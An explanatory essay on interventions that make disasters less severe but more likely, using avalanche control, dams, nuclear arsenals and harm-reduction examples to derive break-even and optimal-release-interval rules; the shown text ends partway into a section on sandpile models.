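# Interventions that make a disaster less severe but more likely

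## Risks that build up, and how acting on them can set them off

Avalanche control is the practice of deliberately triggering avalanches, usually with explosives, before they happen on their own. Highway and railway operators do it above mountain routes, and ski resorts do it above their runs. When snow builds up above a road, crews close the road, set off a charge, let the snow slide, clear any that reached the road and reopen it. They expect more avalanches over the winter than if they left the slope alone, but much less harm from each one.

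A similar trade-off arises when fuel builds up in a forest, strain on a fault, gas in a deep lake or debt in a credit boom. Trying to make the eventual disaster smaller can also set it off or make such disasters more frequent. Avalanches are a good place to start because the whole cycle fits into one winter and road services keep records of it.

One of the largest programmes protects Rogers Pass in British Columbia, where the Trans-Canada Highway runs beneath 135 avalanche paths in about 40 kilometres. Soldiers fire 105 mm howitzers from 16 positions at about 270 targets, according to *Facts*, a page from Parks Canada, the national parks agency. Over the past 20 years they have averaged 20 control missions a year, ranging from 8 to 41. The army has done this for more than 60 years and will continue for now. *Military to continue avalanche control in B.C.'s Rogers Pass* (The Canadian Press,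 2026) describes this as an apparent reversal of a decision to stop in 2027.

When an explosive charge triggers an avalanche, the energy comes mostly from the weight of snow already on the slope. *Artificial avalanche triggering*, from the Swiss institute for snow and avalanche research (SLF), explains that the pressure of the blast can start a fracture in the snowpack, for instance in a weak layer. The fracture spreads and the slab above it slides off.

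### Terms

The snow on the slope is the *load*, the quantity that builds up and that some event can discharge. A *release* is an event, natural or triggered, that discharges some or all of the load. *Triggering* means causing, on purpose or as a side effect, a release that would not otherwise have happened at that time. Using a charge to set off an avalanche on Tuesday that would otherwise have happened on Thursday counts as triggering, even though the number of avalanches that week stays the same. An *accumulating risk* is a danger whose potential size, likelihood or both grow with the time since the last release.

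*Likelihood* is the probability that the disaster happens within a stated period, such as one winter. The *hazard rate* is the chance of the disaster per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate of a real slope jumps during a storm, but if it were a constant 1 percent a day, the likelihood of a slide within 100 days would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

*Severity* is the harm done if the disaster happens, and *expected harm* is likelihood multiplied by severity, summed over the possible outcomes. In an invented example, a slope left alone has a 20 percent chance each winter of a slide that costs $1 million and a 2 percent chance of one that costs $20 million. Expected harm is 0.20 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = $0.6 million. Regular blasting makes ten small slides certain, at $20,000 each for clearing and lost traffic, but eliminates the $1 million slide and halves the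 chance of the $20 million one. Expected harm drops to 0.2 + 0.01 × 20 = $0.4 million, even though the chance of having some slide rises from 22 percent to 100. If the blasting instead leaves the chance of the big slide at 2 percent, expected harm is $0.6 million, the same as without blasting.

### Making a release smaller, or choosing its moment

So a good deal depends on whether blasting really makes large slides rarer, unless severity can fall by some other route. It can.

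Avalanche control is usually explained as a way to limit the size of avalanches. According to Avalanche Canada's *Explosives triggered avalanche*, crews use explosives to remove snow "before it can build up enough to create very large avalanches". Sum (2015) gives the same reason in *Request for Change in Title 8 Section 5357*, a memorandum from the head of California's workplace safety regulator, and adds that the blasts change the layering of the snowpack so that it is less vulnerable to large slides later.

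Choosing when an avalanche happens reduces harm in a different way, by allowing people to be kept out of its path. A slide that could crush a truck does no harm to one waiting behind a barrier five kilometres away, however large the slide is. Parks Canada's bulletin *Temporary Area Closures for Avalanche Control* (2026) provides for closing avalanche paths and the ground next to them in Banff and two neighbouring parks, generally for 24 to 36 hours, so that nobody is near when staff trigger the snow. Troms County's *How Avalanche Control is Conducted*, from northern Norway, describes both methods, with crews triggering avalanches while the road is closed and keeping them small through regular detonations at the right time.

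One explosion may both reduce the size of a slide and control when it happens, but these effects have different requirements. Reducing size requires frequent releases that each remove enough load. Controlling the timing requires that people can get out of the way and that the slide happens roughly when intended. Traffic can wait a few hours, but a village under the slope can evacuate only its people, so a well-timed slide of full size would still destroy the houses.

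Better protection for people and property can also reduce severity when the release comes. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call structures that divert or dissipate a moving avalanche "passive" methods and the triggering of small slides an "active" one. A deflecting wall costs money to build, but it lowers severity without making any avalanche more likely.

### How well avalanche control works

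The evidence for timing is fairly good. *Quantifying the Effectiveness of Active Mitigation on Transportation Corridors* (Hamre, Greene and Margreth, 2016) uses records from road and railway programmes in the Americas and Switzerland. It defines residual risk as the share of all avalanches reaching a road or railway that came down naturally while it was open. Where crews used explosives as well as closures, this share ranged from 2 percent at the Lukmanier Pass in Switzerland (7 of 338) to 25 percent at Stevens Pass in Washington State (2 of 8). It was 12 percent (24 of 204) at Little Cottonwood Canyon in Utah, one of the most intensively blasted sites. At two American sites that relied on forecasts and closures alone, the shares were 25 and 88 percent.

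The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of explosives. At both sites that relied only on closures, officials were reluctant to close the road on a forecast alone, so it often stayed open until the first avalanche blocked it. The 88 percent figure comes from Snake River Canyon in Wyoming, which has only two main avalanche paths and seldom sees much activity after the first slide. Some secondary roads in Switzerland get below 10 percent with modest blasting and long closures. The measure can also fall without drivers becoming safer. If ten slides a decade hit open road and crews double the total by bringing harmless slides down onto closed road, the residual risk halves, but ten slides still hit open road. The figures do support the conclusion that most of the snow reaching these roads arrives when the public is not there.

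In *Avalanche Accidents Involving People Along Transportation Corridors*, Glassett and Techel (2014) compiled 408 accidents on roads and railways in the United States, Canada, Switzerland and Italy since 1900. The number of people killed also fell significantly in all four countries between 1978 and 2014, despite growing traffic. Colorado had no avalanche deaths on its roads between the start of its forecasting and control programme in 1992 and the end of the data in 2014. Glassett and Techel credit entire programmes, which include protective structures, staff training and the winter closure of some of the worst passes, so these figures don't isolate the effect of explosives.

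Triggering avalanches deliberately also shortens road closures. In March 2026 a storm hit Rogers Pass with nearly twice the snowfall forecasters had predicted. Nolan Deck, writing for the ski site Unofficial Networks, reports that crews fired 271 artillery rounds and 15 remote charges and brought down more than 700 avalanches, 37 of them large enough to destroy a car or a building. The highway closed for 65 hours. Parks Canada estimated that without artillery it would have closed for about 294 hours, but this is the operator's own estimate of a hypothetical. CFJC Today's *Rogers Pass highway closure extends into third day* (2026) reports that heavy rain made artillery less effective and bombing from helicopters impossible.

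There is little evidence that regular blasting makes avalanches smaller. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Effects of Explosives on Avalanche Frequency and Magnitude* (2025) describes a long-held belief that it makes them more frequent but smaller, but adds that, to its authors' knowledge, "no formal publications provide data supporting this assumption". The document outlines a study, scheduled to run until June 2026, that would compare the same avalanche paths before and after regular blasting began, using aerial photographs and tree damage to fill gaps in the older record.

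Evidence from one Colorado avalanche path gives some reason to doubt that frequent blasting keeps snow off the road. In 2015 the state installed five remote-controlled gas exploders on Stanley Mountain, above US Highway 40, to stop snow from piling up by blasting it often. *Do remote-controlled avalanche exploders really work?*, in The Journal, reports that debris had been reaching the road about once every 1.6 years and that the interval has not changed since. Ethan Greene, who directs the Colorado Avalanche Information Center, said the rate had hardly changed since the 1970s. He also thinks the programme works well, and total closure time during control work has decreased, so a programme can evidently be worth running even if snow reaches the road as often as before. Colorado brought in the exploders as part of a plan to phase out artillery, so the before-and-after comparison may be between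 two ways of blasting, not between blasting and leaving the snow alone.

### How the likelihood goes up, and who gets hurt

Deliberate triggering makes an avalanche more likely by design, and the crew does not fully control the slide that results. On 28 February 2024, the largest of the Stanley exploders set off a slide that spread across several paths and buried the highway, closing it for more than three and a half hours. In March 2026, control work in extreme conditions buried the road between Banff and Jasper in several places. The Jasper Local's *Icefields Parkway remains closed "until further notice"* (2026) reports that the road reopened on 26 March, five days after the slides.

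Crews can also trigger avalanches by accident. Stoffel and colleagues (2013) discuss secondary avalanches, which a blast releases outside the target slope. Possible causes include the air blast and ground vibration. Crews therefore have to clear a larger area than the target path.

A slope can still carry a dangerous load after a charge brings nothing down. Crews in one area needed 12 charges before anything moved. A Swiss avalanche specialist told Swissinfo that a blast without a slide is "almost like a stability test" and makes it easier to decide whether to open a road. That seems partly right, but slopes sometimes pass the test and then slide. *Post-Control Avalanches* (Ferrari, 2010) uses its title as the name for slides that occur after control work is complete, with no new snow in between. Ferrari adds that the name implies nothing about the cause, so these slides are not necessarily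 delayed effects of the explosives.

Accidents can also become more likely even if no extra snow comes down, because drivers or builders who feel safer may take less care.

Many of the remaining accidents involve the crews, because closing a road removes the public and sends workers in. Glassett and Techel counted six fatal accidents on roads and railways between 1995 and 2014, four of which involved workers clearing snow or debris on closed roads. Delayed or secondary avalanches accounted for 29 percent of accidents involving workers from 1978 onward, compared with 8 percent of those involving road and rail users.

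Explosives used to trigger avalanches can kill ski patrollers, either directly or by setting off a slide that catches them. In December 2012, Sum reports, a hand-thrown charge at Alpine Meadows in California started an avalanche that killed a member of the team that had thrown it. Los Angeles Times' *Squaw Valley resort fined $20,000 after avalanche control explosion* (2017) describes the death of a patroller when a charge exploded close to the body. On 26 December 2025, at about 7:30 in the morning, a slide caught two patrollers at Mammoth Mountain (2025) before the ski area opened to the public. According to The Inertia (2026), two of their colleagues had set it off with an explosive, and one of the buried patrollers died the next day. California's regulator cited the resort for several failures, including not making sure that the path was clear of patrollers before the blast. The resort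 is contesting the citations.

Greene, Jamieson and Logan (2014) report in *Fatal Occupational Injuries of Avalanche Workers in North America* that avalanches have killed an average of 0.6 avalanche workers a year in the United States since the 1950s, with 12 deaths in the most recent five years. These figures cover all avalanche work, not only blasting, so they overstate the number of deaths from triggering avalanches. They also leave out deaths caused by the explosive itself, like the one at Squaw Valley.

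### Holding a release back

The trade-off reverses when people suppress or delay releases, which leads to fewer but possibly larger events. *Obstacles to Clear Thinking about Natural Disasters* (Berger, Kousky and Zeckhauser, 2008) gives the example of fire suppression around Yellowstone, where undergrowth and dead wood accumulated over years of putting out fires. It also discusses levees, which often prevent flood damage but raise flood heights by squeezing the water into a narrower channel.

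Levees resemble fire suppression more in their results than in how they work. When fires are suppressed, unburned fuel builds up in the forest and can feed a later fire, but the floods a levee blocks do not accumulate in the river and return together years later. Whether delay is dangerous therefore depends on what happens to the load in the meantime. A fence that holds snow on a slope until it melts in spring ends that winter's danger for good, but no seasonal change relieves the strain on a fault.

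### Dangers that do not build up

Some dangers have a constant hazard rate, which means the chance of the event in the coming year doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. The Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics' *Finding a sensible balance for natural hazard mitigation with mathematical models* (2013) describes how Jerome Stein and Seth Stein, who model the costs and benefits of disaster protection, use an urn to explain how these dangers differ from ones that build up. Some balls in the urn are marked E, for event, and the rest are marked N, for no event. Each year somebody draws one ball.

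Suppose the urn starts with 1 E-ball and 99 N-balls. If the drawn ball always goes back, the chance of an event is 1 percent every year, even after a century of quiet, so an event is never overdue. We can model a danger that accumulates by putting the ball back, adding one more E-ball after each quiet year, and taking E-balls out after an event. After 25 quiet years, the urn holds 26 E-balls among 125, and the chance of an event the next year is about 21 percent. After an event, the chance drops and then starts to climb again.

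What triggering can achieve depends on this difference. In the urn that gains E-balls, an early release removes some of them and makes the following years safer. Triggering adds an event but leaves next year's chance at 1 percent if the urn never changes. It could still reduce later harm if the event grew larger with time, though no more likely, or if people chose a time when nobody was in the way.

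Large earthquakes are a disputed case. Strain accumulates where tectonic plates meet, which suggests that the probability grows over time, as in the urn that gains E-balls, but earthquakes are too irregular in time and place to tell from the record whether this is so. As of 2013, planners routinely assumed a constant probability, while researchers did not know whether the chance of a large earthquake on a given fault stays constant or drops after each one and then grows. The Steins built their model to allow for both possibilities.

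## The break-even rule for a single possible disaster

Suppose engineers want to lower the reservoir behind an old earth dam. If the dam failed with less water behind it, the flood would be smaller. But lowering the water quickly can make the dam's wet bank slip, so the work also raises the chance of a failure.

Let p be the likelihood that the dam fails in a stated period and S the severity of a failure. If the engineers do nothing, expected harm is pS. If the work raises the likelihood to p + d and cuts severity by a fraction r, expected harm becomes (p + d)(1 − r)S. It falls only if

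(p + d)(1 − r)S < pS.

S cancels. Dividing both sides by p + d leaves 1 − r < p/(p + d), and therefore

r > d/(p + d).

The right-hand side is the *break-even reduction*, the smallest fractional cut in severity that offsets the rise in likelihood. The intervention reduces the harm by rS if the dam would have failed anyway, which has probability p. It also adds a probability d of a failure that would not otherwise have happened, which would cause harm of (1 − r)S. At break-even, the expected reduction in harm, prS, equals the expected added harm, d(1 − r)S.

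| Likelihood before | Likelihood after | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 50% | 51% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |

The last three rows all add one percentage point to the likelihood of failure, but the required cut in harm ranges from half to about a hundredth. Among 1,000 dams like this one, if the likelihood goes from 1 to 2 percent, about 20 fail instead of 10, so each flood has to be half as bad for total harm to stay the same. If it goes from 50 to 51 percent, about 510 fail instead of 500, so each flood only has to be 2 percent less harmful.

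The break-even reduction in severity depends on the proportional rise in likelihood. If an intervention multiplies the likelihood by k, the break-even reduction is 1 − 1/k, which is 50 percent for a doubling, 67 percent for a tripling and 90 percent for a tenfold rise. A 10 percent cut in severity offsets a likelihood about 1.11 times as high, such as a rise from 1 percent to 1.11 percent or from 50 percent to 55.6 percent. A small cut justifies added probability only when the disaster was already likely or the added probability is tiny compared with the original probability.

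The break-even rule doesn't depend on the size of the disaster because two floods that each do 50 units of harm add up to the same total as one that does 100. Anyone who thinks the single large flood is worse would accept a smaller reduction in severity for the same increase in likelihood.

Because the rule depends only on proportional changes, it can sometimes give an answer when nobody knows p. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, suggests that smaller nuclear arsenals might make war more likely, though they would limit the destruction in the worst wars. Estimates of the chance of war differ widely. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy thought the chance of the Soviets going to war was between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than 1 in 100. Whichever of them was right, a measure that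 doubled the chance of war would have had to halve its severity to break even. A measure that added one percentage point would have had to cut severity by 2.9 percent on Kennedy's lower figure and by at least 50 percent on Bundy's.

### Triggering the disaster for certain

If the engineers breach the dam on purpose, or a crew brings down an avalanche, the event becomes certain. Then p + d = 1 and the break-even reduction is 1 − p. An event that had a 1 percent chance of happening must become 99 percent less severe. If the chance was 20 percent, the required reduction is 80 percent, and if it was 90 percent, the required reduction is 10 percent. Smallpox inoculation, before vaccines, was the same kind of choice because it deliberately gave people a usually milder case of the disease.

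It is hard to cut the harm by 80 or 99 percent just by making a release smaller, but evacuating the valley first can do it if most of the harm would have been deaths rather than wrecked houses.

The invented slope in the avalanche example has a 20 percent chance each winter of a slide that costs $1 million. Bringing the snow down for certain breaks even if it costs $200,000. The regular blasting in that example causes ten small slides at $20,000 each, which total $200,000, so eliminating the $1 million slide produced no net gain. All of the gain came from halving the chance of the $20 million slide.

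The formula also assumes that the triggered event eliminates the danger. If the original disaster still has probability q of happening later in the same period at full severity, as when a slope slides again after control work, expected harm is (1 − r)S + qS, and the required cut rises to 1 − (p − q). With p at 20 percent and q at 5 percent, the required cut is 85 percent. If q equals p, only a 100 percent cut breaks even.

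### How the horizon changes the answer

The choice of period alone can determine the answer, as the table shows for a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year.

| Horizon | Chance of the event | Cut needed to justify triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 99% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 90% |
| 30 years | 26% | 74% |
| 100 years | 63% | 37% |
| 300 years | 95% | 5% |

The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* also gives the 30-year figure, as the chance that a home on a 100-year floodplain floods during a 30-year mortgage. Every row of the table describes the same danger, added up over a different period. A planner who picks a long enough period can therefore justify setting off almost any disaster if doing so makes it slightly smaller.

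This is hard to accept in the nuclear case. *Nuclear weapons*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the typical annual risk of some kind of nuclear war at around 0.25 to 2.5 percent and extrapolates this to 20 to 80 percent over the century. At the upper figures, starting a war on purpose would break even over one year only if it were 97.5 percent less destructive than the war it replaced. Over the period to the end of the century, it would need to be only 20 percent less destructive. Scouras notes that the United States considered and rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet Union did the same when China was becoming a nuclear power.

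One problem with the long view is that triggering the disaster brings the harm forward. At 1 percent a year, the disaster takes 100 years to happen on average. People live without it until then, and they may use the time to remove the danger. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 percent chance that the dam fails and a 3 percent chance that someone replaces it first. The chance that it ever fails is then 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent, so breaching it is justified only if that cuts the harm by at least 75 percent, however far ahead the planner looks. Discounting future harm at 3 percent a year, with no chance of replacement, gives the same 25 percent. People dispute whether to discount deaths this way, but the replacement argument doesn't depend on it.

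The other problem is that the load may build up again. Comparing one triggered event with 300 years of danger makes sense only if triggering it brings 300 years of safety. If the snow, strain or gas returns within a decade, we have to compare the harm per year with and without triggering, over many cycles.

Using too short a horizon can also mislead. Suppose the dam has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, and lowering the reservoir adds one percentage point in the first year only but makes any flood smaller for as long as the water stays low. Over one year, the engineers need a 50 percent cut in severity to break even. Over 30 years, the chance of a failure rises only from 26.0 to 26.8 percent, so a 2.8 percent cut is enough. The 30-year horizon is better here because the benefit lasts that long, but the calculation still has to distinguish a one-time risk from one that recurs every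 year. If the work permanently weakens the bank and the chance stays at 2 percent a year, the 30-year likelihood is 45 percent and the required cut is 43 percent.

Long horizons also help check whether an estimate is plausible. In a 2021 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Martin Hellman and Vint Cerf discuss the annual risk of full-scale nuclear war. A risk of 1 percent a day would be far too high, because it would make war almost certain within a year. A risk of one in a million a year would be too low, because it would imply that deterrence could work for about a million years, which is hard to reconcile with the record of near misses. This check leaves a very wide range and can't distinguish a risk of 1 percent a year from 2 percent. To break even, a triggered war would have to be 99 percent less severe if the annual risk is 1 percent, and 98 percent less severe if it is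 2 percent.

A disaster's average frequency can't replace its probability over the chosen period. Cox (2009) points out in *Some Limitations of Frequency as a Component of Risk* that the less frequent of two equally severe risks is not always preferable. Suppose one pump always breaks in its tenth year, and another has a 5 percent chance of breaking in any year, or once in 20 years on average. Somebody who needs a new pump for five years should choose the first, because it will not break in that time, while the second has a 23 percent chance of breaking. Similarly, when a danger accumulates, its long-run average rate overstates the chance of an event just after a release and understates it after a long quiet spell.

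### Average severity and total harm

Some interventions add small disasters without replacing any existing ones. Suppose that without the intervention there is one event with a harm of 100. With it, that event still happens, along with nine new events with a harm of 10 each. Total harm rises from 100 to 190, but average harm per event falls from 100 to 19, which looks like an 81 percent improvement.

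By the break-even rule, a tenfold increase in the number of events means that average severity would have to fall by 90 percent for the total to stay level, so a fall of 81 percent is not enough. The mistake is easy to miss from the average alone because every additional mild event lowers it.

The same confusion appears in arguments about less harmful tobacco products. The Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001) uses a formula from the drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, in which total harm equals harmfulness per use, times intensity per user, times prevalence of use. It also notes that definitions of harm reduction often refer to the harm from a single act, product or user instead of the total. A product that did 30 percent less harm per use would raise total harm by 5 percent if total use rose by half, since 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Advocates of such products tend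 to stress the benefit to people who switch, while opponents tend to stress the risk that abstainers will start using them. The economists Cawley and Dragone model the introduction of a less harmful substitute and derive the conditions under which each side is right.

Counting events without regard to severity produces the opposite error. Cameras that photograph drivers running red lights tend to reduce right-angle crashes, where one car hits the side of another, and to increase rear-end crashes, which are usually less severe. A count of all crashes could therefore make a useful camera look useless or harmful. In a report on crash costs, the U.S. Department of Transportation explains that it converted each crash into an economic cost for this reason when it evaluated the cameras. That evaluation, *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras*, covers 132 sites in seven jurisdictions and finds a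 modest net benefit, because the savings from fewer right-angle crashes outweighed the cost of the extra rear-end crashes. The benefit is small enough that the cost assigned to each kind of crash matters a good deal to the result.

### When likelihood and severity are linked

Nobody planning an intervention knows d and r exactly. Multiplying an estimated average likelihood by an estimated average severity gives the right expected harm only if the two uncertainties are uncorrelated.

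In the dam example, where the chance of failure is 1 percent, the engineers might be unsure how strong the bank is. If it is weak, lowering the water raises the chance of failure to 10 percent, and the bank would probably slip before much water has left, so the severity doesn't fall. If it is strong, the chance stays at 1 percent and the severity halves. The two cases are equally probable.

In the weak case, expected harm is 10 percent of full severity. In the strong case, it is 1 percent of half severity, or 0.5 percent of full severity. The average of the two is 5.25 percent. Averaging likelihood and severity separately gives 5.5 percent and 75 percent, which multiply to only 4.1 percent. The shortfall of about 1.1 percentage points is the covariance of likelihood and severity, a measure of how much they vary together. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages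 plus the covariance.

Multiplying the averages can also overstate expected harm. If the higher likelihood came with the halved severity, and the unchanged likelihood with full severity, expected harm would be 3 percent, but the product of the averages would still be 4.1 percent.

In the original example, lowering the water is worse than doing nothing by both methods, since 4.1 and 5.25 percent are well above the 1 percent the engineers started with. But the methods can lead to opposite conclusions. If a weak bank raised the likelihood only to 1.6 percent, true expected harm would be 1.05 percent, slightly worse than doing nothing, but the product of the averages would be 0.975 percent, making lowering the water look slightly better.

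Risk analysts have debated this problem in the context of terrorism. The US Department of Homeland Security has used the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, and one limitation Cox (2008) lists is that it does not adjust for correlations between the three terms. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, add that such correlations can reverse the order in which the formula ranks risks. When a defender of the formula objected that their evidence consisted of toy examples, they replied that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is logically correct, but a counterexample doesn't establish how often the rankings are wrong in practice.

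Ranking may be especially unreliable here, because the choice is between a rare, severe event and a more likely, milder one. Risk matrices are grids that rank risks by rough ratings of probability and impact. According to Cox's work, as described by the blog Eight to Late (2009), they can do worse than random ranking when higher-impact risks tend to be less probable.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judges the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which multiply the same three terms, to be near the state of the art. It finds multiplication inadequate for terrorism, because the terms can be correlated and can feed back on one another. Analysts can in principle handle correlations by estimating how likely each consequence is given each threat and then multiplying. Feedbacks are harder to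 handle, because a choice that changes one term leads people to change another.

If leaders avoid nuclear war because it would be so destructive, then making it less destructive also makes it more likely, and nobody can set r and d separately. Suppose, for illustration, that every 10 percent cut in severity added 20 percent of the original likelihood. A 25 percent cut would then raise expected harm by 12.5 percent (1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125). A 50 percent cut would break even, and a 75 percent cut would lower expected harm by more than a third. Under that assumption, a cut of less than half is worse than either no cut or a much larger one. If the likelihood instead stayed flat until arsenals were very small, moderate cuts would be the safe ones. Scouras recommends measured, slow reductions that keep parity with the largest adversary, but also says that we often don't know whether reducing arsenals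 would raise or lower the overall risk.

### The cost of the intervention itself

The rule so far treats the intervention as free. If it costs C, and c stands for C/S, the cost as a fraction of the disaster's full severity, expected harm plus cost falls only if

r > (d + c)/(p + d).

A modest cost can dominate this calculation when the disaster is unlikely. A $1 billion disaster with a likelihood of 1 percent has an expected harm of $10 million. An intervention that raises the likelihood to 1.1 percent must cut severity by 9.1 percent to break even if it is free, and by 55 percent if it costs $5 million. At $10 million it would have to eliminate the harm entirely, and above that it cannot break even, because it costs more than the original expected harm.

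C should include other losses as well as the engineers' bill. Lowering a reservoir leaves farmers with less water, and avalanche control closes roads and sometimes kills crew members. Jones-Lee (1984), in *Natural Disasters*, argues that leaving out any significant cost or benefit almost inevitably misallocates resources.

Adding costs and harms requires a common unit, as does calculating r when an intervention affects deaths and damage differently. Jones-Lee imagines a planner choosing between two measures that each cost $400,000. One prevents $450,000 of damage, and the other prevents $150,000 of damage but saves three more lives. A planner who picks the first implicitly values a life at less than $100,000.

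An intervention can also pass the break-even test and still be a poor use of money, because the test compares it only with doing nothing. A deflecting wall might reduce the harm as much without making the disaster more likely, or the money might do more good against a different danger. In another of Jones-Lee's examples, a government spends $85 million to bring expected deaths over a decade down to 2,000 for each of two types of disaster. Moving $37 million from the type that costs more to prevent to the other would raise the first type's expected deaths to 3,000 and lower the second's to 50, saving an expected 950 lives on the same budget.

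## Repeated build-up and release: when early release lowers total harm

The break-even rule compares a single disaster with and without an intervention. When a load such as snow or forest fuel builds up again after each release, managers also have to decide how often to release it, with the aim of minimising average harm per year over many cycles.

A cycle runs from one release to the next. Over a long time,

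harm per year = average harm per cycle ÷ average length of a cycle.

The *renewal-reward result* is that the long-run average equals this ratio with probability 1 (LibreTexts, *Renewal reward processes ensemble averages*). The result still holds when the harm in a cycle depends on the cycle's length, as it does here because a longer cycle leaves more load to release. But each release must reset the system, so that the length of one cycle doesn't affect the next.

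### How often to release

Suppose the load grows by 1 unit a year and every release discharges all of it. If releases come every T years, each one discharges T units.

If harm is proportional to the load released, the interval between releases doesn't matter, because ten releases of 1 unit do the same harm as one release of 10. If harm is convex, say 0.01 times the square of the load, and the load grows by 1 unit a year and is released every T years, then the harm per year is 0.01T² ÷ T = 0.01T, and more frequent releases are always better. But most releases also cause some harm regardless of their size, such as the disruption from closing the road or evacuating the valley. If this fixed harm is 1 per release, it adds 1/T a year, which falls as the interval gets longer.

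With both, a release at load x does harm of 1 + 0.01x².

| Years between releases | Harm per release | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 26 | 0.52 |

Releasing every 10 years instead of every 50 multiplies the number of releases by five, so by the break-even rule harm per release must fall by at least 80 percent, and it falls by 92 percent. Releasing every 2 years instead of every 10 again multiplies the number by five, but harm per release falls by only 48 percent, because most of the remaining harm is a fixed amount that each release causes regardless of its size.

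If releases are T years apart, harm per year is 1/T + 0.01T. Its slope is −1/T² + 0.01, which is zero at the best interval, T = 10. More generally, if the load grows by g a year and a release at load x causes harm a + bx², harm per year is a/T + bg²T. The best interval is then √(a/b)/g, which gives harm per year of 2g√(ab). This interval halves if the load grows twice as fast and doubles if the fixed harm a quadruples.

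Considering whether to wait one more year gives the same answer. At load T, waiting another year adds about 0.02T to the harm of the next release. Once that exceeds the long-run average harm of 0.20 a year, releasing the load is better than waiting.

Planners don't need to know a and b very precisely. If they overestimate the fixed harm of a release by a factor of four, they will release every 20 years instead of every 10, and harm will be 25 percent above the minimum. Being wrong about how harm grows with the size of a release is a much worse mistake. If harm grew linearly, as 1 + 0.01x, harm per year would be 1/T + 0.01, and each deliberate release would add fixed harm without reducing the rest. Harm may also be convex only up to a point. Once a flood is deep enough to destroy a whole village, more water does little further damage there, and splitting a very large flood into two large ones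 could double the harm.

When harm is convex, irregular releases also do more harm than regular ones. Suppose half the cycles last 1 year and half last 19, so the average is still 10. The harm per cycle is 1.01 or 4.61, which averages 2.81, so harm per year is 0.28 instead of the 0.20 from regular 10-year cycles. Triggering a release every 10 years would therefore cut harm by 29 percent without making releases more frequent.

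### Starting with a backlog

A new programme may start with a load that has built up for decades. In the example, a first release at load 50 causes 26 units of harm at once, as much as 130 years of releases at the best interval. The long-run average does not reflect this initial harm, because a one-time harm averaged over ever more years approaches zero.

If the load is certain to come down eventually, waiting increases total harm. Another year raises the harm of the first release by about 1.01 and avoids only the 0.20 that a year of the new cycle would add. Discounting future harm at 3 percent a year roughly cancels this advantage of acting now, because delaying a harm of 26 by a year then reduces its present value by 0.78. Waiting also looks better if the load might disappear harmlessly.

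A short horizon changes the decision much more. Suppose an official expects to stay in office for five years and puts the chance of a natural release in that time at 10 percent. Triggering a release would replace a 10 percent chance of about 26 units of harm with a certainty of 26. Under the rule for triggering a disaster for certain, triggering would have to reduce the harm by 90 percent to be worthwhile, and at load 50 it doesn't reduce it at all. If each official therefore waits, the backlog grows, and the first release would do more harm under each successor.

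Releasing the load in parts can reduce that harm. If crews can discharge the 50 units in five steps of 10, and harm depends only on the amount discharged each time, the total is 5 × 2 = 10, instead of 26 for a single release. That total assumes each release stops where it should. If every attempt has a one in five chance of bringing down everything that is left, expected harm for the whole operation is about 15, and there is a 59 percent chance that this happens in one of the first four attempts.

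Crews could also stop each release early, leaving 40 units on the slope and removing 10 every ten years. This would cost the same 0.20 a year as full releases, as long as nothing else set the slope off. But a natural release could then discharge 40 to 50 units at any time, so partial release saves money at first and leaves much of the danger in place.

### When natural releases come first

The load often releases naturally before the planned release, so each cycle ends at whichever comes first. The same problem appears in University of Chicago lecture notes, where Mr Brown buys a new car every T years, or sooner if the old one breaks down. If a car costs C₁, a breakdown costs a further C₂, and H(T) is the chance of a breakdown within T years, the average cost per car is C₁ + C₂H(T). Dividing this by the average time he keeps a car gives the average cost per year.

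Suppose the harm from a release is again 1 + 0.01x², but a natural release now has a constant 5 percent chance per year. Without triggering, releases come every 20 years on average, at very uneven intervals, and harm averages 0.45 a year. If crews trigger a release whenever the load reaches 11, harm falls to 0.22 a year. Releases become 2.4 times as frequent, so average harm per release must fall by more than 58 percent to reduce total harm, and it falls by 79 percent. Allowing for natural releases lengthens the best triggering interval only from 10 years to 11.

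This assumes that a natural release does no more harm than a triggered one of the same size. If a natural release does three times as much harm because nobody has closed the road, harm without triggering is 1.35 a year. Triggering then becomes worthwhile sooner, at a little under nine years, and lowers harm to about 0.35 a year.

Planned release can also lower total harm when the severity of a natural release stays the same but its likelihood grows over time. Notes from USC (2023) describe the equivalent problem of when to replace a part that costs A to replace before it fails and a larger amount B afterwards. Suppose a planned release does 1 unit of harm and a natural one does 10. If natural releases have a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year, they do 1 unit of harm a year on average, and planned releases only add to it. If a natural release is equally likely to come at any moment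 in the 20 years after the last release, the average wait is still 10 years, but the hazard rate rises as time passes, as in the urn that gains E-balls. A planned release about seven and a half years after the last release then cuts average harm per year by 28 percent.

### A pile of sand on a network

These calculations treat the load as one quantity that is released all at once. On a real slope or power grid, the load is spread over many places, and a failure in one can spread to others. Physicists study this with sandpile models, which Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. Some of these models drift on their own towards a *critical point*, a behaviour called *self-organised criticality*. At that point, one more grain can start a cascade of almost any size, and cascade sizes follow a power law, in which large cascades are rarer than small ones but much more common than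 under a bell curve.

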